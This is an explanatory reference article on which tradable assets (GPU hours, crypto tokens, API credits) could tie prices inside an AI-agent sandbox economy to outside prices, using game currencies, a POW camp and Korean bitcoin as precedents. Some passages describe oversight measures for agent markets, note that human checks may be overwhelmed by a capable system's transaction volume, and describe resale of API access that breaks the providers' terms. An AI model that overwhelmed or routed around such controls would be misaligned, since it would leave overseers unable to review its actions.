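# Assets and credits that AI agents could trade both inside a sandbox economy and outside it

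## Agent sandboxes and how a tradable item ties their prices to outside prices

A sandbox economy is a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another, separated to some degree from the human economy. An AI agent here is a program built on a language model that can plan, use software tools and act for a person or firm, including by buying and selling. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, September 2025) proposed the idea as a way to think about markets that run faster than people can supervise them. In one of its examples, two people want the same holiday accommodation on the same date, and each has an AI assistant bidding for it. One assistant gives way, the other pays it in a virtual currency, and the first later spends that currency on a request its user cares about more.

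The dollar value of a sandbox's own currency, here called credits, depends on what its holder can buy with it and take out of the sandbox. Suppose an item sells for dollars outside and for credits inside. If it becomes unusually expensive inside, people can buy it outside, carry it in and sell it, and as more of them do so the inside price falls. Buying where an item is cheap and selling where it is expensive is called arbitrage, and it pulls the two prices together. An item that agents can buy on one side and sell or use on the other is a boundary-crossing asset. The candidates are prepaid balances with model providers (API credits), crypto tokens that pay for model use, hours on rented graphics processors (GPU hours), stablecoins and other cryptocurrencies, datasets, code, and claims on human work.

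### Permeability and agent currencies

Tomašev and colleagues use "permeability" for how much events inside a sandbox economy affect the outside, and vice versa. They classify sandboxes by permeability and by origin. Someone may build a sandbox on purpose, for instance to test agents safely, or one may form by accident as firms deploy agents that trade. An accidental sandbox with no barriers is just AI agents taking part in the ordinary economy, and they expect something close to that unless somebody intervenes. They consider a fully sealed sandbox useless, since a sandbox's value lies in what it can do for people outside. They also stress that permeability results from many people's choices, so lowering it on purpose takes coordination.

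They fear contagion from a very permeable sandbox. AI agents could set off something like the flash crash of 2010, and the losses would spill through the permeable boundary into the real economy. Following earlier research, they attribute that sudden market collapse to automated trading programs reacting to one another in fractions of a second.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest a bespoke currency for agents. If agents settle their rapid trades in it, a collapse in its value does not immediately become a loss in dollars. The insulation would only be partial, because users might exchange ordinary money for agent currency to get a compute budget (an allowance for running models), or exchange in the other direction to get a "real-world action budget" (an allowance for doing things outside). They want these exchanges regulated, possibly with human oversight, to preserve the separation. They also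 suggest community currencies tied to shared computing resources, with several currencies side by side so that trouble in one need not spread to the rest. They cite design principles for community currencies under which holders could not exchange them at all, or could do so only up to a low limit.

They do not rank assets by how strongly each would link inside prices to outside prices. This matters because controlling the currency may not be enough to keep the two separate. Even if a sandbox's operator refuses to exchange credits for dollars in either direction, agents that can carry two different goods across the boundary can bring one in and leave with the other.

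### Closed, one-way and two-way currencies

The European Central Bank examined an earlier version of this problem in *Virtual Currency Schemes* (2012), a report on the private currencies of online games and communities. It identified two ways these currencies connect to the real economy. People may exchange them for ordinary money or use them to buy real goods and services. The bank used these connections to distinguish three types of virtual currency.

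A closed currency has almost no link to the real economy. The ECB's example is the gold in the online game World of Warcraft, which players earn by playing. The game's owner forbids them to sell it for real money. Users can buy a one-way currency at a set rate, but the issuer will not buy it back. Facebook users, for example, bought Facebook Credits for ten US cents each and spent them on virtual goods inside applications. A two-way currency has both a buying and a selling rate. The Linden Dollar, the money of the virtual world Second Life, traded at around 260 to the US dollar, and its issuer kept the rate steady by selling new Linden Dollars as demand rose.

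The ECB also classed frequent-flyer miles as a one-way currency. Members can earn or buy miles and spend them on real flights, but cannot legally turn them back into cash. A scheme can therefore bar members from cashing out its currency while still letting them spend it on real goods and services, which is the arrangement to watch for in agent sandboxes.

An issuer's rules are also a poor guide to what holders can do with a currency. The Chinese company Tencent issued Q-coin, at a fixed rate to the yuan, to pay for its own online services. Users began to pay one another in it, and some merchants accepted it. Several online games gave out points that players could swap for Q-coins and, on a black market, for yuan. According to the ECB, annual trade reached several billion yuan, and in June 2009 the Chinese authorities banned the use of Q-coin for real goods. Q-coin had become a two-way currency,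 at some cost and risk to its users. So it makes more sense to ask how much a conversion costs than whether the issuer allows it.

### Convertibility, storability and verifiability

Convertibility is how cheaply, and in which directions, holders can exchange an asset for money or goods on the other side of the boundary. An asset may be convertible inward only, outward only, or both ways, and by sale or by use. A holder converts an asset by sale when it hands the asset to a buyer, and by use when it uses an asset it cannot resell to make something it can sell. For example, an agent with a non-transferable balance for running a language model can spend the balance on writing a program and sell the program. Conversion by use usually loses value. If $100 of balance produces software that sells for $60, the agent loses 40% of the value, even though nobody charged a fee.

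Storability is how much of its value an asset keeps while somebody holds it. It matters because trading across the sandbox boundary takes time. The seller has to find a buyer, the payment has to clear, and an operator may want to review the transaction. A machine booking for noon is worthless by one o'clock, whereas a token on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) does not expire, though its price can still fall.

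Verifiability is how easily a buyer can confirm that an asset is what the seller says it is. Anyone can check a transfer on a public ledger in moments. Checking that a large batch of records is accurate and original may cost more than the records are worth, and a buyer who cannot check will refuse to buy or offer less.

An asset can be strong on two of these traits and still fail as a price link because it is weak on the third. For example, a perfectly durable and easily checked item does little to hold up prices inside the sandbox if nobody may take it out.

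### The retention factor

The standard tool for trade between two places is the transaction-cost band. Prices in the two places can drift apart by up to the cost of moving the goods, and only beyond that point does anyone gain by moving them. The measure used from here on is this reference's own adaptation of that band. It is called the retention factor, k, and it is the share of an asset's value left after one crossing:

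k = (1 − c)(1 − q)e^(−dT)

Here c is the cost of crossing as a share of value, including fees, taxes and any value lost in conversion by use, and q is the share of value lost to fakes and misdescribed goods. The asset loses a fraction d of its value per day, and the trader holds it for T days. Convertibility affects c, verifiability affects q and storability affects d, while T depends mostly on how the boundary works. The value of k ranges from 0, meaning no crossing, to 1, meaning a frictionless crossing.

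If crossing costs 5%, 10% is lost to fakes, and the item loses 1% a day over the ten days it is held, then k is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.905, or about 0.77. Together these losses remove close to a quarter of the value, although none of them looks alarming by itself.

The formula is a simplification. An asset's k can differ between moving into the sandbox and moving out of it, and for some assets the difference is enormous. The formula also leaves out risk. If an asset's price fluctuates without a trend, d is zero, but a cautious trader would still want some reward for holding it for ten days, so k overstates how tight the link will be.

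### The two-asset condition

Now suppose two assets, i and j, can both cross. For each, let x be its inside price in credits divided by its outside price in dollars. So x is the number of credits that a dollar's worth of the asset fetches inside. If x_j is higher than x_i, asset j is relatively dear inside and asset i is relatively cheap there, and a trader can try a round trip:

1. Spend one dollar on j outside and carry it in. After losses it sells for k_j × x_j credits.
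2. Spend those credits on i. At outside prices this buys k_j × x_j / x_i dollars' worth.
3. Carry i out and sell it, keeping the share k_i.

The dollar comes back as k_i × k_j × x_j / x_i dollars. The trip pays only if

k_i × k_j × x_j / x_i > 1.

At no point does the trader exchange credits for dollars. The credits serve for a moment in the middle and then they are gone.

For example, a GPU hour might cost 20 credits inside the sandbox and $2 outside, so x is 10 credits per dollar. A dataset might cost 500 credits inside and $80 outside, so x is 6.25. A trader with $50 could buy 25 GPU hours outside as a transferable booking, sell them inside for 500 credits, use the credits to buy the dataset, and sell it outside for $80. Without friction, the trader makes a $30 profit.

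With the frictions restored at the values above for both assets, about 0.77 of the value remains after one crossing and about 0.60 after two, so the $80 shrinks to about $48. The trader loses about $2 despite a price discrepancy of 60%, so nobody will make the trade and the discrepancy can last.

However, a modest reduction in trading frictions can make prices in the two markets move together. With everything else unchanged, the $50 returns about $59 if there are no fakes, about $58 if there is no ten-day wait, or about $53 if there is no 5% crossing cost. Even cutting the holding time for each asset from ten days to seven is enough to return about $51.

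The same condition applies to a trader who carries i in and j out. Together, the two conditions mean that arbitrage is profitable only when the ratio x_j / x_i is outside the price band from k_i × k_j to 1 / (k_i × k_j). The table assumes that both assets have the same k in both directions.

| k of each asset | What the $50 in the example returns | Range in which x_j / x_i can drift |
|---|---|---|
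| 0.99 | $78 | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| 0.95 | $72 | 0.90 to 1.11 |
| 0.90 | $65 | 0.81 to 1.23 |
| 0.774 (the example) | $48 | 0.60 to 1.67 |
| 0.50 | $20 | 0.25 to 4.00 |

The band widens quickly because every round trip needs two crossings, and the losses multiply. A good asset therefore cannot fully make up for a bad one paired with it. If one has a k of 0.99 and the other a k of 0.50, the product is only about 0.50.

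### Why one crossing asset is not enough

If GPU hours are the only asset that can cross the sandbox boundary, a trader who brings them in and sells them for credits can only take value out by buying GPU hours again. In the formula, i and j are then the same asset, so the two x's cancel and each dollar comes back as k squared dollars. Since k squared is never more than 1, the round trip can't make a profit at any price.

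A single asset that trades both inside and outside the sandbox implies an exchange rate. If a GPU hour costs 20 credits inside and $2 outside, people will value a credit at about ten cents. But the asset doesn't fix the overall level of prices in the sandbox. If every price there doubled overnight, the GPU hour would cost 40 credits, people would value a credit at five cents, and nobody could profit from the change. The asset also doesn't fix the prices of other goods, so a dataset that cannot leave the sandbox can cost 50 credits or 5,000.

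Outside prices constrain inside prices only if a second asset can cross or credits are officially convertible, which has the same effect. An operator who buys and sells credits at 10 to the dollar makes the dollar a crossing asset, with an x of 10 and a k close to 1. The inside price of any other item that can cross must then stay near ten times its dollar price, within a margin set by the item's own crossing losses.

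The cryptocurrency boom of 2017 and early 2018 came close to testing this. *Trading and Arbitrage in Cryptocurrency Markets* (Makarov and Schoar, 2019) uses trade-by-trade data from 34 exchanges in 19 countries. Traders could move bitcoin between Korean and American exchanges more easily than they could move won out of Korea, because residents and companies taking more than $50,000 a year out of the country had to give the authorities documents justifying the transfer. A trader who bought bitcoin in the US and sold it at a premium in Korea might therefore be unable to take the profit out of the country. From December 2017 to early February 2018, bitcoin's price in Korea averaged more than 15% above the US price, and the gap reached 40% for several days.

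Over a period when the bitcoin gap exceeded 20%, Makarov and Schoar found that the price of ether (a second cryptocurrency) in bitcoin differed between the two countries by only 3% on average. Traders could move both coins across the border, so they could make the round trip without taking won out of Korea. Ether's price in ordinary money showed a gap as large as bitcoin's. As the two-asset condition predicts, the rate between the two crossing assets stayed fairly close across the two countries, while the rate between either asset and the local money diverged.

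The comparison with Korea is imperfect because Korea had an official exchange rate with restrictions on its use, whereas a sandbox currency might have no official rate at all. The size of the gaps also puzzled Makarov and Schoar, who judged ordinary transaction costs far too small to explain them and noted industry reports that large institutions should be able to get around the controls. They estimated that traders missed at least $2 billion in profit between December 2017 and February 2018. So k alone does not explain the gaps, and the amount of money able to move between the markets probably mattered as well.

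### Ceilings and floors

Many assets cross more easily in one direction than the other, and some cross in only one. Suppose the sandbox operator exchanges credits at 10 to the dollar without charge, a GPU hour costs $2 outside, and k is 0.77. An importer breaks even when the inside price reaches 20 / 0.77, or about 26 credits. Above that price, GPU hours flow in and push it back down, so 26 credits is a ceiling. If GPU hours can also leave, an exporter breaks even when the inside price falls to 20 × 0.77, or about 15 credits. Below that price, GPU hours flow out and push it back up, so 15 credits is a floor.

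Without the right to export, the price of GPU hours inside the sandbox has no floor. The ceiling stays at 26 credits, since anyone can still bring hours in. But if agents have imported too many, or demand for computing inside collapses, the price can fall to 5 credits or to 1 because outside buyers can't buy the hours. The price then depends only on what agents inside are willing to pay to use the hours themselves. An asset that can only be exported has a floor, because outside buyers compete for it, but no ceiling.

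One-way currencies work the same way. A user who could buy a Facebook Credit from the company for ten cents had no reason to pay anyone else more. But the rules set no minimum resale price, because the company didn't convert credits back into money.

Bitcoin prices had an uneven band of this kind. Makarov and Schoar found that bitcoin outside the US and Europe usually traded above the American price and almost never below it. Controls on taking money out of a country would have that effect. A trader can correct a local discount by bringing in dollars, buying bitcoin and sending it abroad, but correcting a premium leaves the trader with local money that is hard to take out of the country. Makarov and Schoar conjecture that demand also played a part, because investors who live with tight controls or weak banks may value bitcoin more.

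These asymmetries affect how the contagion that worries Tomašev and colleagues can spread. If compute can enter a sandbox but cannot leave, a shortage outside will raise the cost of importing it, and inside prices can rise as well. A glut inside won't lower outside prices, at least until agents learn to use the cheap compute to produce something that can leave the sandbox.

### Volume and speed

The retention factor, k, shows when moving an item across the boundary is profitable, but not how much of it can be moved. Suppose the agents in a sandbox use 10,000 GPU hours a day and the operator lets in only 100 a day from outside. Even if those hours cross at almost no cost, with a k of 0.99, supply and demand inside the sandbox will still largely set the inside price. Whoever gets to import the 100 hours keeps the difference between the inside and outside prices.

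A small sandbox takes outside prices as given, but as its share of total trade grows, its own booms and slumps start to move prices outside. Tomašev and colleagues likewise say that how separate a sandbox can be depends on the fraction of economic activity that runs through it. In 2012 the ECB concluded that virtual currencies did not endanger financial stability, citing low trading volumes, few users and a weak connection to the real economy. The Linden Dollar exchange, for example, handled nearly $119 million in all of 2010. The bank added that its conclusion might not hold for a currency concentrated in one country, and gave Q-coin as an example.

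Moving the price in a large market can take a lot of money. Makarov and Schoar estimated that net purchases of 10,000 bitcoins in a day raised the price by about 4%, and that most of the rise was permanent.

How well an asset ties inside prices to outside prices also depends on how quickly it can move between the two markets. Agents can make thousands of trades while a single shipment waits for clearance. If a transfer takes a day, an inside price can halve and recover before the first arbitrageur has anything to sell, and the outside price may not move at all. An asset that transfers slowly can therefore keep average prices in line over a month but give no protection against swings from minute to minute. Bitcoin is fast to transfer by most standards, yet gaps in its price between exchanges often persisted for several hours and sometimes for days or weeks, though the average gap between exchanges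 in the same country was typically no more than 1%.

The boundary's operator can adjust most of these quantities. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, December 2025) recommends a sandbox whose operators define, monitor and control every channel in and out. It also suggests small taxes on transactions between agents, human checks before an agent's output affects real systems, and circuit breakers, which are automatic rules that raise transaction costs, slow down particular agents or halt activity when trading turns abnormal. A tax at the boundary raises c, a human check adds to T, and a rate limit cuts the volume.

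These measures affect some assets more than others. If a perishable item loses 1% of its value a day, a ten-day review takes away almost a tenth of it. A trader in a well-backed stable token can wait out the review without loss, so only a limit on volume or a direct charge will weaken the link between that token's prices inside and outside the sandbox. Tomašev and colleagues describe a leakage problem, in which every channel that lets an agent market affect the real world, and so gives it economic value, is also a way for harm to spread outside the market. They add that human checks may fail at high transaction volumes, when they would matter most, because a capable system could submit more transactions than any staff could read.

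## Earlier closed economies: online games and a prisoner-of-war camp

Many online games have their own currencies, and game companies have spent years trying to stop players from selling them for dollars. EVE Online and World of Warcraft now each have an official token that brings in value from outside the game. Prisoners of war in Germany had no official exchange with the outside, but some still found goods to trade with people outside the camp. Both cases help test whether convertibility, storability and verifiability predict which goods link prices inside a closed economy to prices outside it.

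### How a game-time token works

EVE Online is a space game where thousands of players share one universe and trade in a currency called ISK. In November 2008 its developer, CCP Games, introduced the Pilot's License Extension, or PLEX. GM Grimmi (2009), in *The Way of the PLEX*, explained the system on CCP's behalf. One PLEX was then worth 30 days of subscription, and a sale went like this:

1. A player with dollars to spare buys a PLEX from CCP or an authorised retailer.
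2. The player sells it on the in-game market for whatever ISK other players will pay.
3. A second player, rich in ISK, buys the PLEX and redeems it for 30 days of play.

The first player ends up with ISK, and the second plays without paying a subscription. CCP keeps the dollars and does not buy ISK back, so no dollars come out. The subscription has real-world value to the second player, who might otherwise have paid for it, but this is conversion by use and ends once their own accounts are paid up. CCP also wanted to take business away from unauthorised ISK sellers, some of whom hacked players' accounts to get the ISK they sold.

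World of Warcraft's owner, Blizzard, launched a similar token in April 2015 with tighter rules. According to Blizzard's *Trade a WoW® Token for Battle.net Balance*, a player buys the token with real money and sells it for gold, the game's currency, on a dedicated exchange. Whoever buys it with gold cannot resell it, but can redeem it for 30 days of play or, under an option Blizzard added later, for $15 of store balance. The token never expires, so it is easy to store, and since only Blizzard issues it, nobody has to check whether it is real.

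The token implies an exchange rate between gold and dollars. It cost $20, and SiliconANGLE (2015) reported that its gold price fell from 30,000 to 22,631 within a day of launch. A dollar bought 1,500 gold at first and about 1,130 a day later. Gold had gained value against the dollar, although SiliconANGLE called the change a devaluation of gold.

A player who buys a token for $20, sells it for gold and uses the gold to buy another token can redeem that one for at most $15 of balance, which only Blizzard accepts. The player loses at least a quarter of the money whatever the gold price, because that price cancels out when only one asset can cross between the game and the outside economy. The trade site Game Developer noted that $20 was at least $5 more than 30 days of play cost by subscription, so anyone paying it must want the gold.

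A single crossing asset also doesn't fix the general price level, which changed a lot in EVE. EVE News 24's *PLEX Prices soars over the ~820 Million isk mark* (2014) mentions a time when a PLEX, which then bought a month of play, cost 225 million ISK. CCP later switched to smaller units, and a player's calculations in the forum thread *How Much It Costs to PLEX Your Account* imply a full price of 500 PLEX for a month. *EVE Online's December 2025 Monthly Economic Report* (Nosygamer, 2026) gives an average price of 4.8 million ISK per PLEX that month. A month of play therefore cost 2.4 billion ISK, more than ten times the early price, while the dollar price of a subscription rose far less.

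The token's price does respond to events outside the game. In another forum thread, *Plex Prices?*, a player reported that a Black Friday discount on PLEX pushed its in-game price down to almost 3 million ISK, and that it was back at 3.5 million within 12 hours. This is one player's account, and CCP had other items on sale at the same time, but we would expect this pattern given the price ceiling on an importable good.

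### Unofficial sellers and the way out

Unofficial sellers exchange game currency for dollars when the companies don't. A seller earns the currency by playing, or steals it, then advertises it on a website, takes the buyer's dollars there, and hands over the currency inside the game. Most such games let players give one another goods, so the handover looks like any other transfer, and the dollars never pass through the company's systems.

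These sellers linked World of Warcraft to outside prices when its gold was still a closed currency by the ECB's definition. *Inflation of Virtual Currencies* (Skuhrovec, 2009), a thesis at Charles University in Prague, used prices from the game and from gold sellers. It concluded that unofficial trade determined the price level inside the game, and that long-run inflation came from the game's updates and the exchange rate between the euro and the yuan. Workers in China gathered gold for sale to players elsewhere, so changes in the exchange rate changed what Europeans paid for it. Skuhrovec calls the work simplifying and inaccurate in many respects, so it is better evidence that the link existed than of how strong it was.

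The best comparison of official and unofficial rates comes from Nosygamer (2014), a blogger who tracks EVE's currency trade. The blog recorded an average PLEX price of 719 million ISK on 16 April 2014, which made the official rate $24.33 per billion ISK. The median price among 18 unofficial sellers was $23.92, less than 2% lower. A trader who bought a PLEX for about $17.50, sold it for ISK and then sold the ISK at that median would have received about $17.20. Prices were inside the band, and trading in that direction would have lost about $0.30 per PLEX.

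Illegal sellers should be unable to charge more than the official rate, yet half of the 18 were asking more. These were advertised prices, and some may never have led to a sale.

The two rates did not stay close. Here is how they moved over the next two years:

| Period | Official price of ISK in dollars | Unofficial price |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 2014 | Fell 4.2% | Lowest offer fell 25.7%, median rose 3.1% |
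| February 2016 | Rose sharply | Did not rise with it |

In the summer of 2014, CCP was having some success in tracking down people who had bought ISK, according to Nosygamer (2014). Such enforcement raises the cost of crossing, so the retention factor predicts a wider gap, although the data can't show that enforcement caused it. In February 2016 CCP let players trade skills, and buyers needed a lot of ISK to pay for them. Nosygamer (2016) says the two markets had mirrored each other until then, and suggests that sellers accustomed to lower prices had moved onto the main unofficial website and held prices down there.

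World of Warcraft's unofficial gold seems to have traded at a much larger discount. *World of Warcraft and the battle against black market gold* describes a friend of the writer who paid around $300 for 300,000 gold. A month later, the same amount cost around $160. At the official rate a day after the token's launch, it would have cost about $265, though that rate moved constantly and the two prices may be weeks apart. The article attributes the discount to risk, arguing that nobody would use the black market without getting significantly more for their money. A Chinese gold seller with around 60 staff admitted that the token had hurt business.

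In December 2021, the publisher of Old School RuneScape began taking 1% of the price of most sales on the game's central exchange, partly to hinder people who sell gold for real money. *Market Interventions in a Large-Scale Virtual Economy* (Hogan-Hennessy, Xenopoulos and Silva, 2022) found that illicit gold prices were relatively unaffected. The tax applied to goods sold on the exchange, so a direct transfer of gold between players would have escaped it. A tax on trades between agents in a sandbox could likewise miss direct transfers of credits that are paid for outside it.

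### Radford's camp

R. A. Radford spent part of the Second World War in Italian and German prison camps, and soon after his release he described their markets in *The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp* (1945). The prisoners in his account were officers who did no paid work. They lived on German rations and Red Cross parcels, received roughly equal shares of both, and traded because their tastes differed.

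Cigarettes became money in the camp. Radford describes them as homogeneous, reasonably durable and a convenient size, which made them storable and largely verifiable. Hand-rolled cigarettes failed as money because they were harder to verify. The Red Cross sometimes issued an ounce of pipe tobacco in place of 25 cigarettes, but a prisoner could roll 30 from it by hand. People also broke up machine-made cigarettes and re-rolled them thinner. Buyers and sellers then had to examine each cigarette, and nobody could safely quote prices in hand-rolled ones.

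Prices converged as prisoners moved around and learned more. In the first transit camp in Italy, people seldom visited other bungalows, and prices varied between them. There was a story about a padre who set out with a tin of cheese and five cigarettes and returned with a complete food parcel as well as his cheese and cigarettes. In the permanent camp, every bungalow had a notice board for offers, and prices tended towards equality. The permanent camps in Germany also had a shop with fixed food prices, and Radford judged the market there almost completely unified. Language differences could also keep prices apart. One man who spoke Urdu bought meat from Sikh prisoners and sold them butter and jam, and as others joined the trade, prices in the Indian wing moved closer to those elsewhere.

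The coffee trade took place at Moosburg in Bavaria, in a transit camp of up to 50,000 prisoners. The guards confined the British and Americans to their own compounds, but a sentry would let one or two men through for a few cigarettes. Coffee extract was cheap among the tea-drinking English and expensive at the French trading centre, and the first people to carry it across made small fortunes. Radford, who did not see what happened to the coffee next, found out later that much of it went "over the wire" and sold at very high prices in black-market cafés in Munich. He heard that some French prisoners had made substantial sums in German marks. He calls this one of the few times that the camp's normally closed economy touched another.

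A better measured case came in February 1945, when the German soldier who drove the ration wagon was willing to swap a loaf of bread for a bar of chocolate. Inside the camp, bread cost about 40 cigarettes and chocolate about 15. A prisoner could buy chocolate for 15, swap it for a loaf and sell the loaf for 40, so the trade would have been profitable even if more than half of the value had been lost. The price of bread fell slightly and the price of chocolate rose, as the two-asset condition predicts, but they never reached the driver's one-for-one rate because he could not bring enough bread.

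Nobody had introduced coffee or chocolate as money. The camp also had an official currency, the Bully Mark, a paper note that the shop backed with food, but it fared worse. A Bully Mark was at first worth one cigarette. After supplies of parcels and cigarettes halved in August 1944, it fell to four-fifths of a cigarette and then further. The shop still honoured every note, but by the end only in cups of coffee or unpopular foods such as prunes. Full backing did not protect the note's price because people no longer wanted what backed it. A community currency tied to shared computing, one of the designs that Tomašev and colleagues suggest for agents, could lose value in the same way if its holders began to want something else.

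The camp's leaders also tried to fix prices. The shop's managers could cross out any notice with a price more than 5% off the recommended scale. They raised and lowered the whole scale but barely adjusted it for changes in the prices of particular foods relative to one another. Black-market sales grew until the authorities gave up.

### How far the comparison goes

A sandbox operator could do much of what a game company can, including close accounts, reverse transfers and decide who may redeem what. Blizzard, for instance, lets players buy a token with gold only if they have paid real money for at least a month of play since 2017. Such rules work on the official channel but do much less about payments made elsewhere. Two agents could transfer credits inside a sandbox while their owners settle in dollars outside it. The unofficial resale of API credits raises the same difficulty. Operators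 can still look for suspicious patterns. *No Silk Road for Online Gamers!* (2018) describes a way to find groups of currency sellers from the network of trades inside a game, using listings on two real-money websites as a check, but it also notes that it is hard to match a seller on a website to an account in the game.

Coffee and chocolate are probably the more important precedent, because a sandbox for AI agents would contain many useful things that people outside might buy.

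The comparison is weaker on speed. Radford's best-informed trader walked round every notice board several times a day looking for price differences, whereas software agents could compare every offer in a market continuously. Price gaps inside a sandbox should therefore close sooner, but gaps between the sandbox and the outside economy may not.

A larger difference is that agents can copy some of the goods they sell. When a prisoner sold a bar of chocolate to the driver, the camp had one bar fewer, and this scarcity raised the price. An agent that sells a program outside can keep a copy and go on selling it inside, so exports need not raise the inside price.

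Prisoners also produced very little, and players can make only what a game's developers allow. AI agents can write new software, so an operator can't list in advance every good that could be traded both inside and outside the sandbox. *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026) reported that the agents had written 2,783 programs, at an estimated cost of $520 in inference tokens. They wrote those programs to play a game, but agents with the same ability could write software for buyers outside the sandbox.

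The economist Tyler Cowen, in Scientific American's *What Can Virtual-World Economists Tell Us about Real-World Economies?*, doubted that virtual worlds were good evidence about real economies, partly because most people play for fun and nobody runs the worlds as controlled experiments. Google DeepMind may soon be able to run something closer to an experiment. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) describes a research programme that starts with agents in an offline copy of EVE, separate from live players, and then moves to a related game, EVE Frontier, to study how humans and agents coexist. The offline copy could show how agents trade with one another, but it would have no live players whose trading could link prices inside the game to prices outside it.

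## Prepaid API credits and their unofficial resale

Most AI agents run on another company's models, and the agents' owners pay for every request. The agent's software sends these requests through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and similar companies often pay in advance, and their prepaid balances are called API credits. These differ from the credits used as money in the sandbox examples above.

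Nearly every agent needs API credits and their dollar price is public, so they seem suited to trade both inside and outside a sandbox economy. However, an API credit is only a number in the provider's database, so its holder has no item to give someone else, as an EVE player does with a PLEX. The customer's software sends each request with an API key, a secret string that identifies the account. The provider counts the inference tokens (the units of text it bills for) in the request and the answer, multiplies them by its list prices and deducts the total from the account's balance.

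### What the terms allow

Under OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026), a credit is neither money nor the customer's property. Customers may not sell, give away or trade credits, and OpenAI can cancel the credits and suspend the account of anyone who tries. A May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement bars customers from buying, selling or transferring API keys, so selling the key to a funded account breaks the rules too.

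Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024) are much the same, and its commercial terms forbid customers from reselling its services without its approval. The third set of rules in the table comes from the *Terms of Service* (2026) of OpenRouter, an aggregator that gives customers access to many companies' models through one account.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can customers transfer credits? | No | No | No, not even between accounts |
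| Can they get a refund? | Only where the law requires it | No | Within 24 hours of purchase, or when the account closes without a breach of the terms |
| When do credits expire? | After one year, unless the sale specifies otherwise | After one year, or when the customer closes the account | OpenRouter may cancel them after 365 days |

OpenRouter's refund on closing an account is a limited official way to turn credits back into money, but customers can't profit from it. The money goes back to the original payment method, and since nobody can transfer credits into the account, customers get back at most what they paid. OpenRouter says it never refunds cryptocurrency payments.

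API credits are a one-way currency in the ECB's classification. Like any asset that can be moved into a sandbox but not out, they can limit how high the price of model use rises there but not how low it falls, because owners can't sell unused credits to people outside.

The terms leave room for an agent to make money from credits by using them. OpenRouter expects customers to build models into products for their own customers, but it forbids them to resell API access. An agent may therefore sell a program that a model wrote, but not the requests used to write it. This distinction is hard to apply to agents. For example, an agent that passes a customer's question to a model and charges for the answer is providing a service, but it is also doing most of what a reseller does.

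OpenAI has begun to allow one kind of transfer in its consumer product. *Gifting credits in ChatGPT* explains that some subscribers can buy new credits as a gift and receive a claim link. Anyone with the link and an eligible account can redeem it within 30 days. The credits go to a personal ChatGPT account, not an API account, but some recipients can spend them on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI states that the link has no cash value and cannot be exchanged for money. Even so, an unredeemed link is worth something to whoever has it, much like a voucher. An issuer can also make the claim tradable from the start, as with DIEM, a crypto token that pays for inference.

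### The resale market

People unofficially resell access to models. The reseller forwards customers' requests to the provider and sends back the answers, so the credits stay in the reseller's account. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a large market of this kind for Anthropic's Claude models, which Anthropic does not offer in China. Chinese developers call the resellers "transfer stations". Customers pay them in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. Anthropic never handles this money, just as a game company never handles the dollars that players pay to unofficial gold sellers.

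Resellers usually charge about one yuan (about 14 cents at seven yuan to the dollar) for usage that costs $1 at Anthropic's list price. Qian puts the typical discount at 70% to 90% and mentions prices as low as 5% of the official one. These figures come from public discussions and informal conversations, so they are a rough guide to prices, not a measured average.

*Free tokens for sale* (August 2026), by the sign-in security company Okta, found similar discounts. Okta looked at more than half a dozen advertisements on underground forums and messaging services, and says sellers offer 70% to 90% off subscription prices. One seller claimed to charge 5% to 15% of the official price per token. A configuration mistake revealed that this seller had 881 users, 872 of them active. A second service had fewer than 1,000 users. The Chinese market appears to be much larger, but nobody has a good estimate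 of its volume. Qian cites a February 2026 report by Anthropic about a single network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts.

Resellers can charge so little because they rarely pay the list price. Some misuse promotional credit, which they get for free. Amazon, for example, was offering new cloud customers $100 of credit in July 2026, with another $100 for completing certain activities, and Google offers AI startups up to $350,000. Qian also mentions discounts for companies and universities, and unused allowances on other people's accounts.

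Resellers also use subscriptions. Anthropic sells a plan for a flat $200 a month, and a heavy user can get far more from it than $200 would buy at per-token prices. A reseller can divide one plan among several customers and charge each of them less than the official rate. This is arbitrage between Anthropic's subscription and per-token prices, so it doesn't depend on where the people involved live.

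Some of the supply is stolen. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who received a $25,000 bill for usage he had not authorised, and an organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud. The victim or the provider bears the cost in these cases, so the reseller can profit at almost any price. Qian could not establish how much of the Chinese supply comes from fraud.

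Resellers may also earn money from their customers' data. Every request and answer passes through the reseller's server, and records of a model solving real programming problems are useful for training other models. Several Chinese developers have said that resellers make their real profit from these logs and use cheap access to attract customers. Qian treats systematic sale of the logs as unverified, although datasets of Claude's outputs with no clear origin circulate publicly. If the claim is right, customers give the reseller valuable data as well as money, so the price understates what they give up for access.

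### Why the discount does not measure the cost of crossing

To make money from API credit bought honestly at the official price, a reseller has to charge more than $1 for each $1 of credit, enough to cover payment fees, servers and the risk that the provider closes the account. A reseller who charged 10 cents would lose 90 cents on every sale and would soon stop. A 90% discount therefore doesn't show that API credits have a k of 0.1, meaning that they lose nine-tenths of their value when resold.

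Resellers in China charge much less for Claude than it costs in the United States, even though it is hard to get in China and many developers there want it. Barriers to trade normally raise prices, as with bitcoin in Korea, so we would expect Claude to cost more in China if resellers bought all their supply at list prices. The lower price means that resellers get their supply for less than the list price, that their product is worse than the official one, or both.

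In an invented example, a reseller charges 10 cents for what should be $1 of usage. Its promotional, shared and stolen supply costs an average of 6 cents. Servers, payment fees and replacing closed accounts cost another 3 cents, and the reseller sells the logs for 2 cents, which leaves a profit of 3 cents. The discount is 90 cents, but only the 3 cents for servers, fees and replacement accounts is a cost of crossing. If the reseller secretly used a cheaper model, its supply could cost less than 6 cents, and the discount would partly reflect the poorer product.

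The resale price limits what an honest holder could get for an unwanted balance. Customers who can buy access for 10 to 30 cents on the dollar won't pay 80 cents to someone who claims to have a leftover corporate balance, especially when they can't check the claim. Measured against the official price, k for exporting an API credit through this market is therefore at most about 0.3. Competition from cheap supply causes most of that loss. If providers ended promotions and stopped the fraud, resale prices would rise and an honest exporter could keep more of the credit's value, even though forwarding a request would cost the same.

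### Checking what a reseller delivers

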